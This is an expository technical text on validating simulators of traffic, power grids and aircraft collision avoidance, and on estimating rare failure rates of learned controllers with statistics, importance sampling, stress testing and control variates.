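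Validating the two models on a day with a different green time would distinguish them, but both would pass again on a second day with the same signal plan. An analyst could, for instance, calibrate them on the morning plan and then predict the flow under a different afternoon plan. That comes closer to what a city needs to know about a learned controller, whose signal timings may fall outside the recorded range.

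Vehicle trajectories, which record a vehicle's position at short intervals from video or from the vehicle itself, would also distinguish the two models. The first car would cross the line after 2.5 seconds in model A and after eight seconds in model B. FHWA treats trajectory data as one of the main elements of a newer approach to calibration, together with libraries of parameters for simulated drivers and scenarios. To fit a car-following rule, an analyst can move the leading car exactly as recorded, use the rule to move the car behind, and adjust the parameters until the simulated gap stays close to the real one. The analyst can then validate the fitted rule on drivers whose trajectories were not used in the fitting.

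Even trajectories can only be used to estimate a parameter if they include situations where it affects driving. In the Krauß rule that SUMO and CityFlow build on, a car following at a steady speed keeps a gap of $v\tau$, its speed times the driver's reaction time. The braking rate $b$ does not affect that gap. An hour of smooth traffic can therefore determine $\tau$ very well and leave $b$ almost unknown, although braking matters a great deal in a near miss.

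### Whether simulated near misses track real crashes

Crashes are rare, so safety researchers often count near misses using surrogate safety measures. A common one is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car is 12 meters behind another and moving 10 m/s faster, the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. For crossing paths, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

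FHWA's Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM) reads the trajectories from a traffic simulator and counts such conflicts. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) points out that crash records reveal problems slowly and can't be used for a signal strategy that nobody has installed yet. To validate SSAM, researchers compared 11 pairs of intersection designs in simulation, ran the same designs in four simulators, and compared simulated conflicts with real crashes at 83 intersections in British Columbia.

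The researchers modeled each intersection's morning peak in the simulator VISSIM, counted the conflicts and compared them with the intersection's crash record. Conflicts explained about 41% of the variation in crashes ($R^2 = 0.41$). The correlation between the intersections' rankings by conflicts and by crashes was 0.46. There were roughly 20,000 simulated conflicts for every recorded crash, and the ratio differed between types of conflict.

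A conventional model based on traffic volume did better, with an $R^2$ of 0.68. A city trying to predict which intersections have the most crashes would therefore have done better using traffic counts than simulated near misses.

The correlation between conflicts and crashes across the 83 sites is weak evidence that conflicts can be used to compare signal controllers. Busy intersections have more of both, so traffic volume alone could produce much of the correlation. Two controllers at the same intersection serve the same traffic, so conflicts are useful for comparing them only if they help predict crashes beyond what volume predicts. A better test would be to follow intersections where the signal timing changed and check whether simulated conflicts predicted the change in crashes.

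FHWA also found that the simulations produced too few conflicts between vehicles on crossing paths, such as a left-turning car and oncoming traffic. These collisions tend to be more severe than rear-end ones, so a controller that moved risk from rear-end conflicts to left turns might look safer in SSAM while making the intersection more dangerous.

Calibration can improve a simulator's match with real near misses without making the simulation realistic. In *Simulated Traffic Conflicts*, Essa and Sayed (2015) compared near misses, or conflicts, simulated in the traffic simulator VISSIM with those extracted from video of a signalized intersection in Surrey, British Columbia. After calibration, the numbers of simulated and real conflicts correlated well. But the simulated conflicts happened in different places, and Essa and Sayed concluded that the model did not capture how real conflicts arise.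 A controller could therefore reduce simulated conflicts without affecting real ones.

### August 1996: a stable simulation of an unstable grid

On August 10, 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes how engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, tried to reproduce the outage in simulation. The WSCC was the council that coordinated the region's utilities.

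At 15:42, a heavily loaded line in the Northwest sagged close to a tree and disconnected. Its 1,300 megawatts moved to other lines, and voltages fell. Five minutes later, two more lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to disconnect because of a fault in their protection. Power started to swing back and forth between the northern and southern parts of the grid, and the swings grew for more than a minute until the lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

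This sequence of failures had caused one of the largest outages in the region's history. The engineers entered it into the standard model planners had been using, which the region's utilities had built from their own data. In the simulation, the swings died away and the grid stayed intact. Voltages did not decline as they had in reality, and the frequency dip after the McNary failures was only 60% as deep as the recorded one.

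Kosterev and colleagues made five changes:

- They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current line between Oregon and Los Angeles with a detailed one. The real line's controls had reached their limits and added to the swings.
- They added automatic generation control, which raises output at selected plants to restore the grid's frequency. Simulations of this kind normally leave it out. Here it had increased the load on lines that were already stressed.
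- They stopped large steam plants from raising their output immediately when frequency fell, because real boilers can take minutes to respond. This brought the simulated dip in frequency very close to the recorded one.
- They modeled the voltage controls and limits at plants on the lower Columbia River.
- They changed how customers' equipment responds to voltage, adding electric motors to represent air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

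The corrected simulation reproduced the swings closely. The table gives their frequency and damping. Successive swings shrink when damping is positive and grow when it is negative.

| | Recorded | Corrected simulation |
|---|---|---|
| When the swings began | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After other plants raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the breakup | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

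With damping of −7.62%, each swing is about 60% larger than the last. Engineers at Powertech Labs reported that the standard model gave damping of +8.1%, which makes each swing about 40% smaller. The model therefore wrongly showed the swings shrinking instead of growing.

Powertech's figure comes from a discussion printed with the paper, in which Morison, Yirga and Kundur describe a rival model. Their model also reproduced the growing swings, but it had no motors and instead assumed that more of the customers' equipment draws constant power whatever the voltage. In their view, the direct-current line and the generation control were not fundamental causes, and adjusting the stabilizers at three power plants in Southern California would have prevented the instability. Kosterev and colleagues found that extra capacitors in the Northwest would have prevented it.

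The two models fit the same event but implied different remedies, much as models A and B fit the same traffic counts. The remedies are compatible, and both groups agreed that the assumptions about customers' equipment had a very large effect. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the other group had chosen load assumptions to produce the instability, without regard to what equipment customers were running, and that a model that fits well in one set of conditions may fit poorly in others. Kosterev's group had better physical reasons for its own load assumptions, since the failure happened on a very hot Saturday. But it too had changed them because its simulation was still too stable after the other four corrections.

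The way to settle such a dispute is to test both models on an event that neither was fitted to. John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked in the same discussion whether the improved model could also reproduce earlier generator failures at the Palo Verde nuclear plant. The reply included a promise of further results from the direct-current model in later papers, but no answer to his question. Hauer also pointed out that a working group had reported nearly all of the other modeling problems years before the outage.

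According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the utilities began mandatory performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results to correct the models. Repeated testing is necessary because, as Allen and Kosterev (2013) warn in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, models drift away from the real system as new equipment arrives and small discrepancies add up. Customers' equipment remains the hardest part to model. According to a presentation published by NASPI (2013), a North American group that promotes high-speed grid measurements, engineers can tune load models to explain past events, but can expect them to predict future behavior "only in principle, and not in detail".

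### Odessa, 2021 and 2022: solar plants that should have stayed connected

The model errors in Texas involved the control software of individual solar plants. On May 9, 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired plant near Odessa and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment cleared the fault quickly, but solar output fell by 1,112 megawatts. Grids routinely have to withstand such faults, and planners had expected the solar plants in the area to stay connected.

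*Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its regional partner Texas RE, traces a loss of solar power mostly to inverters, the devices that convert a solar plant's direct current into alternating current. Some inverters disconnected because their software briefly lost track of the grid's waveform, and others because of a very short spike in voltage. Some plants also took longer than they should have to return to full output.

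The usual planning simulation could not have predicted many of these responses. It combines the three phases of the alternating current into one smoothed value, while inverter protection can react to a spike on a single phase that lasts a few thousandths of a second. Electromagnetic transient simulation is more detailed and can represent such spikes, but it takes much more computing. It also needs the actual settings installed in each plant, because the wrong settings will make its results wrong too.

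NERC and Texas RE recommended correcting the inverter settings and checking plant models much more strictly. On June 4, 2022, before plant owners had made many of the corrections, another fault near Odessa cut solar output by 1,711 megawatts. Conventional plants also disconnected, bringing the total loss to 2,555 megawatts. The report *2022 Odessa Disturbance* found that several of the same plants had failed again. Replaying the first event had identified the faults correctly, but the plants remained at risk until their owners changed the equipment.

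### April 2025: a grid that had passed its security check

Before the Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025, operators' calculations showed that the grid could withstand the loss of any single component, according to the trade publication Digital Substation (2026). The grid still collapsed when high voltage caused a chain of disconnections.

The mechanism involves reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates the effect using a typical setting, at which a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for every megawatt it produces. When large plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in under a minute, they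 also stopped absorbing about 100 megavars, and the voltage rose.

At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage. The plants connected through it had been supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists losses of 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts a second later. Within a few more seconds, Spain and Portugal had lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.

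When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network there was 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435, so a check of voltages on the main network would have shown nothing wrong. Albustami and Taha explain that the protection measured voltage on the other side of the transformer or inside the plants, where it was higher, and that standard security checks do not consider the protection settings. These checks also calculate only the state the grid will settle into after a failure, and a relay may disconnect another plant before the grid gets there.

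Even a more detailed model would have failed if it had assumed that plants followed the official rules. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings differed from the requirements, and some plants disconnected too early or without the required delay. Small rooftop systems also disconnected, and grid operators could not observe most of them. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that another 208 megawatts of small wind and solar plants quickly reduced output or disconnected for reasons the investigators could not establish.

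After the blackout, engineers at the French grid operator RTE built a model of the Iberian system from a snapshot of the network. ENTSO-E's expert panel used RTE's simulation software to study voltage stability. Chiaramello and Rosiere (2026), who work at RTE, report that the simulations closely reproduce the recordings. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia (more heavy spinning generators) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

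Those two conclusions are about events that never happened, so no recording can confirm them directly. They depend on the model having the right mechanism as well as the right voltages. The evidence for the mechanism is fairly good because it extends beyond the simulation to recordings of the order of the disconnections and relay settings that investigators could inspect. Evidence about the earlier oscillations is less settled. ENTSO-E describes the operators' measures against them as successful. But EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies paid for, judges those measures relatively ineffective because damping was close to zero in the periods it analyzed.

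The panel recommends changes to both the grid and the models. It wants plants to respond to voltage, operators to automate the switching of voltage-lowering equipment, and someone to verify the protection settings. For the models, it recommends saving a common model of the European grid immediately after any major event, so that investigators can replay the event from the same starting point.

Albustami and Taha propose a check that predicts the voltage at each relay before the relay can operate. In their case studies, it flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the time the relays take to act. They tested it against detailed simulations, including one of a 2,000-bus grid designed to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, so the results show that their faster calculation agrees with a slower one. On a real grid, the check would require knowing the relay settings, though it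 does identify plants whose data are too poor for a conclusion.

### Whether anyone can validate a model of an open system

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Their main examples were models of groundwater and nuclear waste sites, but the argument applies equally well to models of roads and power grids.

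Natural systems are open, unlike the closed system of a mathematical proof, in which the premises contain everything relevant. Models of natural systems need inputs that people know only incompletely, and influences from outside the model can change the result. A prediction may fail because of an error in the theory, the inputs or the measurements, and it may succeed because two errors canceled out. More than one model can also fit the same observations, as models A and B did.

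Oreskes and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees. Each successful prediction, especially a risky one, makes a model more credible, but no number of them proves it. They also object to calling a model "validated", because the word suggests to the public that the model accurately describes reality. They give little weight to a calibrated model's match with the data, because the analyst adjusted the model until it matched. Such a model often needs adjusting again when new data arrive.

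Engineers generally reply that they use "validation" in a different sense. Robert Sargent's tutorial *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2011) defines it relative to a purpose and a range of conditions. For example, an engineer can decide whether a junction needs another lane without knowing the complete truth about traffic. Kosterev and colleagues took this approach in 1999. Their stated aim was to capture the mechanism of the outage so that BPA could choose the right reinforcements, and they set four criteria for the match with the recordings.

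This reply answers the objection about truth and makes validation possible in practice, but it deals less well with the problem of rival models. Powertech's model also reproduced the growing swings and implied a different reinforcement. The purpose of the exercise was to find the best repair, and comparing models with the recording could not settle that by itself, although it was enough to reject the standard model.

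The reply also depends on stating the purpose narrowly enough to test. "Suitable for evaluating signal timing" is too broad, because models A and B would both qualify on the recorded counts. Engineers could check a narrower claim, such as "predicts the flow within 5% when green times are between 15 and 60 seconds", by varying the existing signals within safe limits for a few days. This would provide some real evidence for the simulated results of a learned controller restricted to that range, at least for average flow. Live use also produces new data of this kind. On Interstate 24 in Tennessee, it allowed engineers to measure the mismatch between simulation and road.

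## Estimating how often a controller will fail

A good controller rarely fails, so an engineer often has to estimate its failure rate from a record that contains no failures. A simulator's average traffic flow is easier to check. Every signal cycle provides another measurement, so a city can check it within days.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a controller has the same small probability $p$ of failing in every hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the others. The probability of $n$ hours without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

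$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller runs for $n$ hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$ per hour, a result known as the rule of three. To claim fewer than one failure per 10,000 hours, an engineer therefore needs about 30,000 hours without a failure, or 3.4 years at one intersection. If the controller fails once during the test, the engineer needs about 47,000 hours in total.

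Claims about deaths need much longer records. At the rough US average of one death per 78 signals per year, 234 signals would have to run for a year without a death to show that a controller is no deadlier than average. A controller exactly as safe as average would pass this test only 5% of the time, and one ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time.

Running the controller at 100 intersections would produce 30,000 hours in less than two weeks. The formula treats these hours as equal to 3.4 years at one intersection, but two weeks in June include no snow and no school traffic in the dark. Hours at different intersections are also not independent if the same software runs at all of them. A bug in how the controller handles the change to winter time would affect all 100 on the same night, and a test in June would not reveal it.

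### Two arguments from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that testing cannot show that software meets the strictest safety requirements. Its main example is a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

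They also considered two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one program they cite, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

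The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail together. But if a shared weakness makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Learned controllers trained in the same simulator may be even less independent, because they all learned from the simulator's mistakes about traffic.

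Butler and Finelli found one case in which testing could support claims of very low failure rates: a system that makes decisions slowly but that engineers can test quickly. They set it aside because few real-time systems are like that. A grid controller that acts every five minutes fits the description, at least in a simulator. It makes 36 million decisions in 3 million hours, and if each took a tenth of a second to simulate, the test would take six weeks. If the controller never failed, that would put its failure rate below one per million simulated hours. However, Butler and Finelli's calculation treats each input as an independent trial, and these inputs would not be independent because a grid's state at 12:05 is usually much like its state at 12:00.

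In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system with a clean record will keep working. They used Bayesian statistics, which combines the test results with what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability that a system with $t_0$ clean hours will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

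$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and even odds of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free observation first. After the 30,000 failure-free hours that the rule of three requires, the chance of getting through the next 10,000 hours without failure is 75%.

A strong prior belief that the controller is reliable would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is even odds of surviving a million hours without failure, and the tester has only 1,000 hours for testing. To reach that goal, the tester essentially has to believe the odds are that good before the test begins.

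They looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief and found that most of it supports only modest claims. If a development method has produced $n$ successful systems out of $n$, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 20 successful controllers from the same training procedure, the next would still have a one in 22 chance of being unsuccessful. Mechanical engineers can make a part stronger than it needs to be, but software has no clear equivalent, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under a measurable load. This seems to apply to neural networks too.

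Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that only another long clean run can rule this out. Retraining a neural network can change its decisions in any situation, so a cautious engineer would restart the count of clean hours after each retraining.

These arguments apply to claims that a controller will almost never cause a death or a blackout, not to more modest claims. If the worst likely failure of a signal controller is a traffic jam, one failure per 10,000 hours may be good enough, and a city with many intersections can feasibly test for that rate.

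### What more simulation can and cannot reduce

A simulator can provide far more hours of testing than a street can. CityFlow ran 72 times faster than real time on a very large network, and at that speed simulating 30,000 hours would take about 17 days. But the resulting bound would apply only to how often the controller fails in CityFlow.

An estimate from a simulator contains two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from running the simulator a limited number of times, and model error comes from differences between the simulator and the real system. Only sampling error shrinks with more runs. The plain Monte Carlo method is to run the simulator $N$ times under ordinary conditions and divide the number of failures by $N$. If each run fails with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Relative to $p$, this is

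$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

When failures are rare, estimating their probability $p$ from $N$ independent runs gives a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, where $Np$ is the expected number of failures. A standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. If one run in a million fails, that requires 100 million runs. If each run simulates one hour and takes 50 seconds to compute, one machine would need 158 years, and 1,000 machines about two months.

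Now suppose the controller fails in one hour per million in the simulator but in ten per million on the street, because real drivers sometimes block the intersection. After 100 million simulated hours, the estimate would be about 1.0 per million, give or take 0.1. After 10 billion, it would be about 1.00, give or take 0.01. The margin of error would shrink tenfold, but the estimate would still be only a tenth of the real rate. Worst-case bounds on model error are usually far too loose to help with failures this rare.

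A measured failure rate also depends on the choice of test scenarios. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) tests a grid controller that relies mainly on optimization and short simulations; its learned components made no detectable difference. In a public challenge, the controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios that its developers had not used before, a failure rate of 9% with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 14%. That interval accounts for chance in which scenarios the organizers drew. It would describe failures on a real grid only if difficult situations were as common there as in the challenge.

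### Importance sampling

Most of those 100 million runs are uneventful. Importance sampling saves effort by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the exaggeration. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ under the modeler's assumptions, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the controller fails in it and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the sum of $p(x)I(x)$ over all scenarios. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution $q(x)$ leaves this sum unchanged:

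$$P_{fail} = \sum_x p(x)\,I(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from $q$, with each failure weighted by $p(x)/q(x)$. The experimenter can therefore choose a $q$ that produces many failures, each with a small weight.

For example, suppose a signal controller gridlocks an intersection only when all detectors on one road fail during a rush hour. The modeler assumes that this happens in one hour out of 10,000, and the controller then fails 1% of the time, so its overall failure rate is one per million hours. The experimenter makes the detectors fail in half of 20,000 runs. Of those 10,000 runs, about 100 end in gridlock. Each counts $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ times, and the estimate is

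$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{20{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

The standard error is again 10%, because there are 100 failures, but the experimenter needed 5,000 times fewer runs.

The runs measured only the 1%. The modeler supplied the figure of one rush hour in 10,000 for how often the detectors fail together, and the estimated failure rate is proportional to it. If they actually fail together in one rush hour out of 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The simulated results would not reveal the mistake, and the reported error would still be 10%.

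Importance sampling can also miss failures that occur in conditions where nobody expects them. If the same controller also gridlocked in one ordinary hour per million, its true failure rate would be about two per million. But 10,000 ordinary runs would have only a 1% chance of including one of these failures. The estimate would almost always be about half the true rate, again with a reported error of about 10%.

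The best $q$ would sample only failures, in proportion to how likely they are, but choosing it would require already knowing the failure probability. In practice, methods search for a good $q$ in rounds. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of scenarios, keeps those that came closest to failure, shifts $q$ toward them and repeats. After the last round, it fixes $q$ and draws a new batch to estimate the failure probability.

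Another approach, subset simulation, splits a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. A one-in-a-million blackout might require six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the one before. The program estimates the six probabilities separately and multiplies them. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2025) used this method on a small nine-bus test grid and needed less computing than plain Monte Carlo.

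### Rare overloads on a simulated grid

*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method can save and which assumptions remain. It examines a very common fault, a short circuit between one of a line's three phases and the ground. Protective equipment disconnects that phase for a fraction of a second and then reconnects it, usually without consequences. Occasionally the disturbance makes power swing across the grid and overloads a distant line or transformer. The study involves no learned controller, but estimating how often a controller lets such overloads happen would pose the same problem.

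The study used a 240-bus model of the western North American grid. Simulating this grid in detail takes about half a minute per simulated second, so the study also used a simpler model, fitted to the detailed one, that takes about 0.2 seconds per run. In each run, a fault hits one of 329 lines, and the program adds up how long each line is overloaded during the next ten seconds, so two lines overloaded for three seconds each count as six seconds.

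The cross-entropy method adapted $q$ over 20 rounds of 250 runs, keeping the worst 25 each time. Both methods then estimated the probability that the total would exceed a given threshold:

| Total overload time | Cross-entropy estimate | Plain Monte Carlo estimate | Cross-entropy computing time | Plain Monte Carlo computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 seconds | 5.60% | 5.61% | 1.2 hours | 6.1 hours |
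| Above 5 seconds | 0.77% | 0.79% | 5.5 hours | 12.6 hours |
| Above 10 seconds | 0.27% | 0.29% | 7.9 hours | 15.4 hours |

The saving was smallest for the rarest event, where importance sampling should help most. Part of the saving also came from using fewer runs. Per run, the cross-entropy method was less precise than plain Monte Carlo at the lowest and highest thresholds. Almada and colleagues explain that the method shifted its sampling toward the largest overloads whatever the threshold, so the samples did not always suit the event being estimated.

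The close agreement between the columns shows that the sampling worked, but it does not test the simplified model, which both methods used. On lines that Almada and colleagues had not used for fitting, the model's average error in the state of the grid was about 10%. They caution that this does not establish how accurate its overload times or rare-event probabilities are. A small error can greatly change the estimated probability if it moves many runs across the threshold.

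The probabilities also depend on how long the phase stays open. Almada and colleagues assume that this time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 seconds, and say that the distribution is not based on records of real protection equipment. Under that assumption, the phase stays open for more than half a second in 0.7% of faults. If the mean were 0.2 seconds, the figure would be 8%, and the estimated probability of any overload that needs such a long opening would be about twelve times as high.

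### Searching for the most likely failure

Engineers who can't trust a failure rate may still want to know how a controller fails. Adaptive stress testing searches for this directly. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it as a Markov decision process in which the learning program plays the environment. The controller under test stays fixed. The program chooses everything the simulator would otherwise leave to chance, and looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure:

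$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E$$

Here the actions $a$ are the environment's, and $E$ is the set of failure states, such as collisions.

In the example, a car approaches a crosswalk at about 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian crosses. At each step, the program receives a penalty that grows with how unusual its choice is, measured in a version of standard deviations from the expected behavior. If the run ends without a collision, it receives a large extra penalty that increases with the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. The distance term lets the program improve before it has found any collision. To get the highest reward, it has to cause a collision using the most ordinary behavior possible. An earlier version needed a separate search for each starting position, while the 2019 version trains a single network for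 a range of positions and speeds.

For a traffic signal controller, the program could choose when cars arrive and which detectors fail, and count it as a failure when a queue blocks the intersection behind it. It might find that one stuck detector and a slightly busy side street are enough to cause this. An engineer could then fix the problem without knowing exactly how often it would happen.

A search for a controller's most likely failure produces one or more examples of failure, not a failure rate. Suppose controller A can fail in only one way, with a probability of one in 10 million per hour, while controller B can fail in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in 100 million per hour. The search makes A look ten times worse, but B fails 100 times as often. Calculating the failure rate would require adding up the probabilities of all the ways a controller can fail, including those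 the search didn't find.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that no controller could have avoided and to find the same kind repeatedly. They reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the reward. Grid researchers use a similar method to find the "instanton", the most probable path to an extreme event such as a blackout. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes how importance sampling can then concentrate on scenarios near that path, so a search for likely failures can also be the first step in estimating how often failures occur.

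A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) train simulated ships to cause collisions with a ship under test. They distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure. They write that a system counts as safe if a limited search finds no failure or if the estimated probability is low enough. The first condition seems too generous, because a poor search would satisfy it for almost any system.

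### ACAS X: 75 million simulated encounters

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a good test of these methods because its developers had more data and larger simulations than any traffic or grid project described so far. It warns pilots about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace an older system, TCAS. Engineers computed its decision rules by optimizing them against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, so it has much in common with a learned controller.

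Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce results from simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The failure in question is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The table gives the number per 10,000 simulated encounters:

| Set of encounters | Size | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
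| LLCEM | 6 million | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| SAVAL | 75 million | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

ACAS X did better in all three sets, by 17% to 54%. This is fairly strong evidence that it is safer than TCAS, because the result does not depend on one choice of encounters. But ACAS X's failure rate is about 100 times higher in the last set than in the first. It differs by a factor of two even between the two large sets, where sampling error should be only a few percent. More simulation could not determine which rate applies to real flights, because that depends on how often aircraft get into each kind of encounter.

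Lee and colleagues, who were part of the FAA's validation team, used adaptive stress testing to find out how the remaining failures happen. They took two-aircraft encounters from the LLCEM model, which is based on a large body of US radar data. Their simulator updated the aircraft once per second. Sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, which determined how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It therefore never needed access to the internal workings of ACAS X.

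The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. It was designed to cause collisions and started from encounters likely to produce them, so this is not a failure rate of 18%. In one case, the two aircraft crossed in altitude just after one was told to climb, before its pilot had started to respond. That aircraft was now the lower one, so it climbed toward the other. In other failures, an aircraft turned fast while descending steeply, or a pilot first flew the opposite way from the instruction. Lee and colleagues judged some of these combinations to be very unlikely in practice. In the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had just missed it.

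They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same random seeds and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. A city could compare a learned traffic-signal controller with its existing one in the same way. This would expose faults the new controller introduces and leave out jams that no controller could prevent.

The simulator's assumptions limited what the search could find. For instance, the simulator assumed noise-free sensors, so the search could not find near collisions caused by false readings. The FAA also flew prototypes on test aircraft. Such flights can show how real sensors and pilots behave, but they could not have confirmed the simulated rate, because measuring a rate of 1.7 per 10,000 to within 10% would take more than half a million encounters. The developers used the stress-testing results to assess and improve the system, and in September 2018 the standards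 body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

An experimenter who runs the same situations in both the simulator and the real world can combine the results into one estimate of the controller's failure rate. This estimate is more precise than one from the real trials alone, and it is free of the simulator's bias.

Suppose a city tries a new signal controller for 20 randomly chosen hours, and the average delay is 62 seconds. An engineer replays the same 20 hours in a simulator, with the cars arriving exactly as recorded, and gets 50 seconds. Over 10,000 simulated hours of all kinds, the average is 53 seconds. The simulator underestimates delays, but its results suggest that delays in those 20 hours were about three seconds shorter than usual, so a better estimate of the real average is 65 seconds.

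Statisticians call this the method of control variates. Let $\bar Y_n$ be the average of $n$ real trials, $\bar F_n$ the average of their simulated counterparts, and $\bar F_N$ the average of a much larger number of simulated trials. The combined estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_n + \beta\,(\bar F_N - \bar F_n)$$

The example used $\beta = 1$. A constant bias in the simulator raises or lowers $\bar F_N$ and $\bar F_n$ equally, so it cancels out. With the best choice of $\beta$ and plenty of simulation, the variance of the estimate is

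$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real results and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The $n$ real trials are therefore worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$ trials without a simulator. With a correlation of 0.9, 20 real trials carry as much information as about 105. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only about 27. The simulator has to predict which hours will be bad, even if it gets the size of every delay wrong.

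Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to predictions from any source, including machine learning. Its basic form uses $\beta = 1$, which is close to ideal if the simulator is good. If real and simulated results have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, 20 real trials give an estimate as precise as 100 would without the simulator. At a correlation of 0.5 the simulator adds nothing, and below that it makes the estimate less precise.

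Robotics researchers have recently begun using this method to test learned policies. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, a system for evaluating robots that handle objects. The experimenters draw test environments at random, run real trials in a random subset of them, and pair each real outcome with a simulated one. They then use the pairs to correct the results of many more simulations and calculate a confidence interval for the robot's real performance.

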